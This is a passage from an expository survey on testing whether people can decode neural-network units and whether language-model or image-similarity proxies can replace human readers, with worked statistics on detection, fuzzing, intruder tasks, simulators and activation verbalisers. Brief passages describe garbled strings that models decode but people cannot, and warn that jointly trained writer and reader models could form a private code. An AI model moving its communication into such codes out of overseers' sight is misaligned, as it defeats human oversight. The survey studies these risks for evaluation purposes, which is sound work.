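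A useful new word has to be general enough to apply in many situations, specific enough to be informative, and within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the last condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone. This condition makes decodability depend on the reader, since a concept a grandmaster can learn may be far beyond a beginner.

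Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. People would struggle to talk about houseboats if they had to define "house" every time. Some units have short, accurate descriptions in ordinary words, such as the one that appears to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. Researchers therefore have to check unit by unit to find out how often people need new words.

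Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to become less like human ones once models exceed human ability, because people do not yet have the concepts behind superhuman performance. This is contrary to another objection, that the concepts will become more alike as models improve. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for Hewitt and colleagues' view from a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers could still contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to extract, so the fall does not prove that they use new ones.

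The AlphaZero study supports only part of the argument. It suggests that people can learn machine concepts they did not have before, but the grandmasters learned from examples and did not need a new word. Schut and colleagues say that other fields may require new language. Hewitt and colleagues have trained new words that a language model understands, including one that controls the length of its answers and one for the model's own idea of a good answer. Researchers could test whether people can understand such a word by teaching it to them with examples and then asking them to apply it to new cases. The result would depend on how much training the readers had received, because someone who has never learned the word would gain nothing from reading it.

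## Can a language model or similarity metric stand in for the human reader?

Testing people on every unit costs too much at the scale of current research. The estimate for GoogLeNet is roughly $3.60 per unit, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents. Most studies therefore replace the person with a proxy reader, usually a language model. For images, the proxy can be a similarity metric, a program that rates how alike two of them look. A proxy's score is evidence of human decodability only if people would get a similar score on the same test.

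### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text, along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of the neuron. Given only that explanation, it then predicts the neuron's activation on every token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and that these were worse than explanations written by people.

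Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually test a mixture of the most strongly activating excerpts and random ones. As with the names of image units, testing on such a sample can fail to reveal that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but is explained as "the word 'stop'".

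In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it is active at all. They introduced two tests that many later studies use:

- In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a passage, and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage.
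- In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether they are the words that activate the latent.

Suppose a latent is active on the word "the", but only in legal contracts, and its explanation is just "the word 'the'". The test has 50 passages where the latent is active and 50 where it is not, and 40 of the inactive passages also contain "the". In detection, the language model accepts all 90 passages that contain the word, so it is right about 60 of the 100. In fuzzing, each passage has one marked word, which is the word the latent is active on in the active passages and a random word in the inactive ones. If one word in twenty is "the", the language model wrongly accepts only two or three of the inactive passages and is right about 97% of the time. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the explanation has the right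 word but not the right context. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

Tests that use a language model as the reader are cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes testing 540 latents with 100 passages per test. Half of the passages activated the latent, and these were drawn from all levels of activation. Writing the explanations cost $5 and scoring them cost $45, or about nine cents per latent. The language model also read every language in the study, which few human readers could have done.

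*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind as one of eight metrics for comparing more than 200 sparse autoencoders. A language model describes a latent, then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. A low score could mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the description is poor, or that the language model misapplied a good description. Karvonen and colleagues note that such scores often fail to distinguish one autoencoder design from another.

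Scores from different studies are comparable only if the tests have the same share of active passages. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point this out in *RouterInterp*, which applies detection to "experts", parts of a language model that each process only some of the tokens. A reader that always answers "active" gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the passages are active, but only 0.26 when 15% are.

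Like the formulas for scoring names, these tests don't measure a unit's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that is active mainly on text about business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. The unit promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a description based only on the activating text would leave war out. Across several models, descriptions based on activating text were usually better at predicting what activates a unit, while descriptions based on its effects were better at predicting the output.

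### Calculating a score from image similarity

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the two-image task for vision models and calls the result the Machine Interpretability Score.

Each question uses the same images as the human task: the strong references (E⁺), the weak references (E⁻), and the two new photographs, one strong (q⁺) and one weak (q⁻). A similarity metric f gives a number for any pair of images. The calculation first averages the similarity between a photograph q and the images e in one set of references:

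s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over all e in E

It then finds how much closer the photograph is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The metric favours the correct photograph when Δ(q⁺) is larger than Δ(q⁻). The last step converts the gap into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ( [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] / α )

Here σ is the sigmoid function used in logistic regression, and α controls how large the gap must be for the answer to be nearly certain. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 questions about the same unit.

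Suppose the strong photograph has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so its Δ is 0.25. The weak photograph has 0.35 and 0.40, so its Δ is −0.05. The gap is 0.30, and with the published value of α, 0.16, the probability is σ(1.875), or about 87%. With no gap it would be 50%, the same as guessing. (The value 0.16 makes sense only as a divisor. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying the gap by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 65%, whereas the published scores reach 99%.)

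The "without humans" in the title applies only to the units being scored. The similarity metric, DreamSim, compares images using several vision networks, and its developers fine-tuned it to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues also set α using human scores for 5% of the 767 units in the 2023 study of nine vision models. The validation still isn't circular, because the judgements behind DreamSim were about pictures, not units, and fitting only α leaves little room for overfitting. But DreamSim's reliance on human judgements is a reason to expect the score to work best on images like those people judged.

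### How high the correlation could go

Over those 767 units, the score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80. Whether that is good depends on the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any metric could reach given the random error in the human scores. With about 30 answers per unit, the random error in the score of a unit that people get right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of

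√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points

Suppose the units' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even a metric that gave the true accuracy of every unit would then have a correlation with the measured scores of only

10 / √(10² + 7.3²) ≈ 0.81

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 0.82 by simulating people's answers as weighted coin tosses. The score is therefore close to the highest that any metric could get on these data. To find out whether a new metric is better, researchers would need more human answers per unit.

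The choice of similarity metric mattered a great deal for individual units, where two older metrics, LPIPS and DISTS, reached correlations of only 0.50 and 0.70. All three metrics still ranked whole models much as people did, and with DreamSim the correlation between model averages was 0.98. Averaging over dozens of units cancels many of the errors, so a metric accurate enough to compare models may be too inaccurate to judge a single unit.

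A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, so the researchers also used the score to choose new units. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network, then gave 236 people the usual task. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Their accuracy on the two groups was close to the predicted averages of 0.99 and about 0.6. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, but choosing units from the two extremes inflates this figure because such units are easier to tell apart.

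The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study of nine models had found no such relationship. The new result may well be right, since nine models are too few to reveal a moderate trend, but it depends on the assumption that the score tracks people's accuracy equally well in hundreds of models that have never been tested with people. The score also shares the weaknesses of the human task, including its reliance on extreme examples and the option of answering by elimination.

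### Finding the passage that does not belong

When a language model scores badly on detection, the explanation may be at fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes explanations by adapting the word-intrusion task to latents. The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, all within the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The words that activate the latent are marked in the four passages, and random words are marked in the intruder. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

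The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the most strongly activating tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The table shows the ordinary correlation for each proxy.

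| Proxy | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Similarity between passages | 0.48 |

If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points and each human score comes from about 15 answers, the same kind of calculation as before suggests a noise ceiling of roughly 0.9. The best language models are then not far below it.

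The last row comes from a small model that turns each passage into a vector, so that a program can measure whether activating passages are close together. This worked far less well than DreamSim did with pictures. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the model represents the passage as a whole and cannot use the marks around the active words.

The study's main weakness is that its readers build sparse autoencoders. They may notice patterns that others would miss, so 65% may be too high for lay readers. There is also little evidence on how much human readers differ. Two labellers' scores had a correlation of 0.87 over 40 latents, but each score came from only three to five questions, so a single answer could change it by 20 points or more. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one labeller's scores and 0.69 with the other's.

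People mostly scored higher than Claude on the same latents. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign because it suggests that the language model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. Today's models are far more capable, so the same check might give a different result with one of them as the proxy.

### Why 97% agreement can be weak evidence

Studies often validate a proxy by reporting how often its answers match people's. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a person labels a latent "active" in 5 of 100 passages. A proxy that ignores the passages and always answers "inactive" matches the person 95% of the time. A second proxy that labels five passages "active", including three of the person's five, matches 96% of the time, only one point higher.

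Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the proxy that always answers "inactive", chance agreement is 95% and κ is 0. For the other proxy, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so κ is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

Agreement can also mislead when most questions are so easy that nearly every reader gives the same answer, even if the two possible answers are equally common. For example, Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with three people, each of whom made 15 predictions for each of 30 latents. On average, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as a person 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between its scores for the latents and the human scores averaged only 0.74.

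Both figures can be right, because a few disagreements lower a correlation more when the latents' scores are close together. Agreement of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements per person, spread over 30 latents. If the proxy's scores are evenly divided between 12, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 15, and the human score is one higher or one lower, at random, for 12 of the latents, the correlation is about 0.79. If the proxy's scores are instead spread evenly from 4 to 14, the same 12 disagreements leave it at about 0.98. The scores probably were close together in this study, since GPT-5-mini's average score was above 90% for four of the five types of autoencoder.

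The correlation of 0.74 shows that 97.3% agreement is not enough to establish that GPT-5-mini's scores reflect which latents people find easier, though it does not prove that the model is a bad proxy. The scores need to reflect this if researchers want to use them to compare autoencoders, and the four best types in the study were within 1.2 points of each other. Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5 and got similar results, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. The scores therefore do not depend much on which of the two models is the judge, but two related models could easily differ from people in the same ways.

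The people and the proxy also did slightly different tasks. Each person looked at the activating passages, wrote an explanation and used it to make predictions, whereas GPT-5-mini used an explanation written by a language model. The comparison is a reasonable check on whether the whole automated procedure ranks latents as people would, but it doesn't test whether GPT-5-mini interprets a given explanation as a person would.

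Lasy and colleagues came closer to the ideal by having people and the proxy label the same 150 passages using the same explanations. They also measured how well people agreed with each other:

| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 0.49 |
| A person and the language model | 86% | 0.60 |

Two people who labelled at random, but said yes as often as these people did, would have agreed about 62% of the time. The language model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, although each kappa is uncertain by about 0.15 and the difference may be due to chance. Much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Without the first row, a kappa of 0.60 might have been mistaken for a failure of the proxy.

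### When a model can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal procedure. At least three people answer the same 50 to 100 questions as the model. The procedure leaves out each person in turn and tests whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the procedure leaves out Ana. For each question, it counts how many of the other two agreed with the model and how many agreed with Ana. The model has the higher count on 8 questions, Ana has the higher count on 12, and they tie on 80. The model is therefore at least as good as Ana on 88% of the questions, and she is at least as good as the model on 92%.

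The model can score lower than Ana and still win, because it is much cheaper. It wins if its 88% is significantly higher than her 92% minus an allowance, ε. With an allowance of 10 points, the model is 6 points above the 82% threshold, which is not statistically significant with 100 questions (p ≈ 0.09). With an allowance of 15 points, it is 11 points above the 77% threshold, which is significant (p ≈ 0.008). Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results. They then repeat the test for Ben and Carla, correct for having run three tests, and pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people, here two of the three.

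At least one of six language models passed on nine of the ten datasets tested. Trying several models and prompts on each dataset made it more likely that at least one would pass, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

A proxy can also pass the test while overstating how accurately an individual decodes representations. Proxies score higher on the test when they agree with the group, and a group is often more accurate than its members. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. A proxy that always matched the majority would do very well on the test, but its accuracy would be 8 points higher than one person's. Researchers who want to estimate an individual's accuracy should also check that the proxy is wrong about as often as individuals are.

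Most crowd studies can't meet the requirement that everyone answers the same questions, because each participant sees only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of questions and three human answers to each, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer. It compares the chance-corrected agreement among the three human answers with the agreement after the replacement. The model passes if replacing a person is very unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if agreement among the human answers is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by no more than 0.04.

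About 100 questions are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of 20 datasets and 18 language models. Of these, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% passed with the best prompt for each. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is little reason to skip the test on another.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgement for a model to match. Agreement in the crowd study of names for image units was close to this limit. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of readers, so researchers should test a proxy against experts and lay readers separately.

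### Using the proxy beyond the people tested

Even a well-validated proxy may fail on new material. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models as substitutes for participants in behavioural research. It argues that agreement with people in one setting cannot rule out systematic errors in another. It cites a comparison across 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

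Validating a proxy for decodability means testing people on a random sample of the units the proxy will score, using the same kind of explanation and readers like those the claim is about. A proxy that matches researchers on a small model's latents may not match lay readers on a large model's latents.

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which uses the human data to correct the proxy's results instead of only to justify them. In its simplest form, the proxy scores every unit and people score a random sample. Researchers then take the average human score minus the average proxy score on that sample and add it to the proxy's overall average. Suppose a language model averages 80% on 2,000 latents, and on a random 100 of them it averages 82% while people average 74%. The corrected estimate for people on all 2,000 is 80% + (74% − 82%) = 72%.

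The correction works even if the proxy is consistently too good or too bad, but its precision depends on how much the difference between proxy and human scores varies across latents. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 latents give the 8-point correction a margin of error of about 2 points. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the margin is about 6 points, and the proxy may add little to the 100 human scores. The correction also applies only to the average, so it does not show which of the other 1,900 latents people would find hard to understand.

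## What happens when the machine reader is more capable than a person?

A language model that stands in for a person may know more than the person and read more carefully. It can then score higher than people would for three reasons:

- It already knows the answer. If the question is what a model will name as the capital of France, it can reply "Paris" without learning anything about the model.
- It works out the answer from the input. Given a film review, it can see that the review is positive and guess that the model will agree.
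- It finds something in the explanation that people would miss, such as a faint regularity across hundreds of examples or a message in garbled text.

Knowledge and inference raise accuracy with or without the explanation, so subtracting a baseline mostly removes them. A pattern that only a machine can find helps only when the explanation is present, so it counts as uplift. With invented numbers:

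| Reader | Without explanation | With explanation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Proxy that knows or infers the answer | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Proxy that finds what people miss | 55% | 90% | 35 points |

The proxy in the middle row greatly overstates people's accuracy. It also understates how useful the explanation is, because a reader who is already 90% accurate without the explanation has little room to improve.

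### Predicting a classifier by doing its job

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced human participants with language models in a study where readers learn about a text classifier and then predict its outputs. The explanations come from the classifier's activations. An algorithm finds directions in them, called concepts, and in the simplest version each concept's description is a list of the words that activate it most. The language model, called the simulator, goes through three phases:

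1. It reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's output for each, in some conditions with the concepts that contributed to that output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, the same balance Hase and Bansal used. The protocol randomly splits the texts between the last two phases. The method is cheap, since more than 23,000 prompts to GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

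Three simulators gave similar rankings of the methods for finding concepts. But when the prompt contained the real class names, explanations did not clearly change GPT-4o-mini's score. Poché and colleagues suspect that it was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown people would rank the methods the same way.

In September 2026, two of these researchers and several new colleagues published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets, with four open models of up to 15 billion parameters as simulators, and found broadly the same ranking. A simulator given only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

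To see why this is surprising, let g be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and e the share of its errors. Half of the texts are errors, so

score = 0.5g + 0.5e

A simulator that always gives the correct label has g = 1 and e = 0, and scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires g + e = 1.4. Since g cannot exceed 1, e must be at least 0.4. If g is 0.9, e must be 0.5. The simulator therefore predicted at least 40% of the errors of a classifier it had been told nothing about.

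The likely reason is that the same texts mislead both models. One task was to tell apart the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, three classes the researchers picked because the classifier often confused them. A surgeon's biography that hardly mentions surgery may look like a physician's to any reader. Some "errors" may also be mistakes in the dataset's labels.

On IMDB film reviews, the simulators without examples gave the correct label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's outputs only about half the time, which is the behavior the balanced design was meant to expose. Balancing the errors therefore detects a simulator that solves the task perfectly, but not one that makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

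Adding concept explanations typically raised the scores of three simulators by only one to three points, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with them. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For the dentist class, one method listed supporting words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as opposing words. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the three medical professions. The clearest gains came from emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't easily find the answer by itself.

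These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. Either way, a score of 0.7 on this test is not evidence that a reader has learned anything about the classifier.

### Hiding the class names

ConSim tries to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Recognising a surgeon's biography is then not enough for a simulator to choose the right label. In this setup, explanations clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's scores.

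The replication tested this fix with a deliberately empty explanation, in which the only concept listed for each class is the class's name. "Class_0: surgeon" contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it reveals the hidden label. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, this explanation raised the score by an average of 13.8 points over no explanation, while the best real method, a sparse autoencoder, raised it by about 11.6. When the class names were visible, the empty explanation raised the score by only 0.2 points.

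A no-explanation baseline does not solve this problem. The simulator could already classify biographies, but it could use this ability only once the explanation showed which label was which, so the ability is counted as uplift. Some of the sparse autoencoder's 11.6 points may come from the same effect, since "dentistry" and "teeth" identify the class of dentists almost as well as its name does. Removing class names from the explanations would not help much either, because synonyms and related words would still identify the labels.

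### Answering from the text instead of the activation

Tests that work directly with internal states have a similar weakness. Some methods insert activations from one language model, the target, into a second one, the verbaliser, which answers questions about them in English. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two of these methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a verbaliser that needs no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations of all tokens at one layer.

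A common benchmark gives the target a text that mentions a country, for example, and asks the verbaliser for that country's currency. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the text and the question without activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
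| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, neither method beat the baseline, although LIT did better on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays. A verbaliser could score well by recovering the text from the activations and then answering with facts learned in its own training, without reporting anything the target had computed.

To check whether the text can be reconstructed from the activations, the researchers trained a separate model to do it. They gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which averaged 64% on the same questions, the same as LIT. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that LIT works by reconstructing the text, though this result doesn't show that it does.

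### Facts that only one model knows

A fairer test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser has not. Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people. They made three versions of this dataset, PersonaQA. The table shows how often LIT correctly named a person's country when Llama was both target and verbaliser.

| Version | Text only | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 36% | 72% |
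| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented countries | 0% | 0% |

If LIT had been reading the target's knowledge, shuffling the countries should have made little difference. Its 72% probably came mostly from associations between names and countries. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

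The researchers also reversed the test by teaching invented facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. LIT gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbaliser would score zero, but that is too strict. The verbaliser had learned at most ten possible answers to each kind of question, so a random guess among them would match at least one time in ten. Patchscopes also gets one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser, and only one has to match. LIT's 45% on favourite foods is harder to explain by guessing.

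These failures may not apply to every verbaliser. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests verbalisers that are fine-tuned copies of the target model. In two model families, the verbalisers beat the targets on yes-or-no questions about PersonaQA. The targets were easy to beat, as they got only about 55% of these questions right, despite answering more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly. Still, the result suggests that a verbaliser can extract some facts that the target has trouble using.

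### Text that machines read better than people

A proxy can also decode an explanation that a person would find unintelligible. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm to turn sentences into strings that look like noise but that language models can translate back. One string that encodes a math problem about starfish begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly."

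The search used two small models, and the researchers then tested five others, including GPT-4o. These models answered 80% of questions about the garbled texts correctly, compared with 98% for the originals. On simple maths problems they scored 54%, down from 88%. Part of these scores came from spotting keywords, because the models still got 54% on the questions and 27% on the maths when given the original words shuffled and mixed with special characters. Duan and colleagues describe the strings as incomprehensible to people but report no human scores. A patient reader might recover some of the content, since words like "starfish" and "arms" survive.

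Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people on grammatical English sentences. One was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by a question about whom the student liked. People answered 32% of questions about this type of sentence correctly, compared with 98% for GPT-5. Across seven difficult sentence types, people averaged 28%, and GPT-5 averaged 89% when allowed to reason at length.

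The study exaggerates the gap for people who can read an explanation at their own pace. Participants saw each sentence one word at a time, with each word shown for 400 milliseconds, and could not go back. They then had five seconds to answer. Most people would probably do much better with the sentence in front of them.

Explanations written by language models may contain more difficult sentences than explanations written by people. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine recent models with human writing and found that all nine used rare word combinations more often. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." Earlier research links both features to slower or more effortful reading, but Clark and colleagues did not measure how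 well people understood the models' text. Newer models do not always score higher on difficult features. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons.

When a model was trained to solve problems in fewer tokens, its language became less like human language. This is a concern for explanations that models write for other models to read, as in natural language autoencoders. Training the writer and reader together could even produce a private code.

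*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that written reasoning from the model R1 was the most useful material for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to understand. These ratings show how difficult people found the reasoning, but they don't measure what people failed to learn from it.

### When people do better than the proxy

A proxy can also underestimate how well people do, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly did in the intruder study. The weakest proxy, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder 27% of the time, little better than guessing.

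The design of that task may explain why Claude's score was not inflated. No language model has learned during training which passages activate a particular latent in a small model, so Claude could not answer from general knowledge. It also could not score well by doing the small model's own task, as the ConSim simulators did. Only noticing patterns that people miss could have inflated its score. However, the human readers were experts, and lay readers might not have beaten Claude.

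### Baselines, shuffling and model errors

A no-explanation baseline is the minimum for any proxy. When it is already near 100%, the experimenter needs harder questions.

A leakage baseline is also necessary if the explanation could reveal hidden labels. ConSim's replication recommends including an explanation that only names the class as this baseline. A method that scores below it may still provide real information about the classifier, but its score does not show that it does.

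Another control shuffles the explanations, so the machine reader gets one that belongs to a different unit or input. Suppose the reader scores 60% without an explanation, 68% with a shuffled one and 72% with the right one. Then 8 of the 12 points gained do not depend on the right explanation, and may come from the style of the text or from general hints about the task. A shuffled explanation can also mislead the reader and push accuracy below 60%, so a study should report all three scores.

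Shuffling does not detect leakage, because swapping "surgeon" and "dentist" between two hidden classes would ruin both a leaked answer and a good explanation. It also does not detect patterns that only machines can read, since changing the explanation would remove those too.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used shuffling differently, to test earlier claims that language models can report their own internal states. In one earlier experiment, a model saw sentences with labels derived from its own activations and had to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input's word vectors could predict such labels as well as the model did. They then fitted the probe that defined these labels to randomly relabelled sentences. The probe still found a direction in the model's activations, but one unrelated to the sentences' meaning,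 and the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common label.

A decodability test could use such an arbitrary direction so that readers can't infer the answer from the input. But a direction with no meaning may have no explanation a person could use.

The replication also recommends oversampling the model's errors. If a fraction m of the test items are errors, a reader who always gives the correct label scores 1 − m. If the model is right 90% of the time, this reader scores 90% on ordinary data, 50% on balanced data, where half the items are errors, and 20% when four in five items are errors. But the no-explanation scores above 0.7 show that a reader can often predict errors too, so oversampling doesn't replace the no-explanation baseline. A score on oversampled data also doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary data. A reader who predicts 90% of the correct outputs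 and 60% of the errors scores 75% on balanced data but would score 87% on ordinary data.

### Weaker proxies and role-play

If a proxy is too capable, the obvious remedy is to use a weaker one. Clark and colleagues cite earlier findings that smaller language models, and models with artificially limited memory, often predict people's reading times better than large ones. Amouyal and colleagues found that the strongest models did equally well on difficult sentences and their simpler versions, so they did not reproduce the difference that people show. The weakest models did badly on both.

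Yet larger models were better at ranking the seven sentence types by how hard people find them, with a correlation of up to 0.93. A strong proxy can therefore rank explanations correctly by difficulty while overstating how well people understand them. Size alone is a poor way to match a proxy to people, since the smallest model in the intruder study predicted human scores least well, and the ConSim replication recommends using better simulators.

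Telling a strong model to act like a beginner is not reliable either. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" methods it has learned, so those methods still shape its answers when it plays a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in which the pupil showed abilities or beliefs that did not fit its assigned profile. The researchers selected the conversations for these mismatches, so the sample doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

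*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a second model as a supervisor, which would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact and let the first model use the fact with that probability. This could limit the knowledge a proxy can use, but the supervisor's estimates would need checking against people. Asking about invented facts, as PersonaQA does, avoids the problem because neither the person nor the proxy has any relevant knowledge.

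### Matching a proxy to 19 undergraduates

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, adjusted their proxies to match a specific group. The task was to judge whether a language model's answer to a competition maths problem was correct, with or without the model's written justification. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test in maths and English each judged eight answers with the justification and eight without, drawn from 40 problems. Three language models judged the answers to all 40, either immediately or after brief reasoning.

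| Reader | Answer only | With justification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 83.6% | 80.9% | −2.7 points |
| Language models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% | +29.8 points |
| Language models, after reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% | +5.8 points |

An experimenter who used immediate verdicts would conclude that justifications are extremely helpful. The students' change has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one of 30 points. In this case the proxy overstated the uplift because it was too weak without the justification.

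Zhu and colleagues therefore let the models reason when they saw only the answer, and had them give an immediate verdict when they also saw the justification. With this combination the change is −0.2 points, close to the students' result. But the researchers chose each setting because it agreed best with these same students, so the match needs testing on new problems and new people.

The way they selected the problems also exaggerates the original mismatch. They chose the 40 so that the models' immediate verdicts, without a justification, were right on half and wrong on half, which guaranteed an accuracy near 50%. This selection also produced the low agreement with the students, a kappa of 0.065, since students who do equally well on both halves will agree with such verdicts about half the time.

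After the models reasoned, kappa rose to 0.48, which looks like moderate agreement but is almost exactly what two equally accurate readers would produce if they made their mistakes independently. In that case, the students and the models would agree on 0.836 × 0.85 + 0.164 × 0.15, or about 73.5%, of the verdicts. If half of the verdicts are "correct", chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.47. The adjustment matched the students' average accuracy without showing that the models make mistakes on the same problems, so these proxies might estimate how often students go wrong but not which answers will mislead them.

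## Does an English description of an activation let a person decode it?

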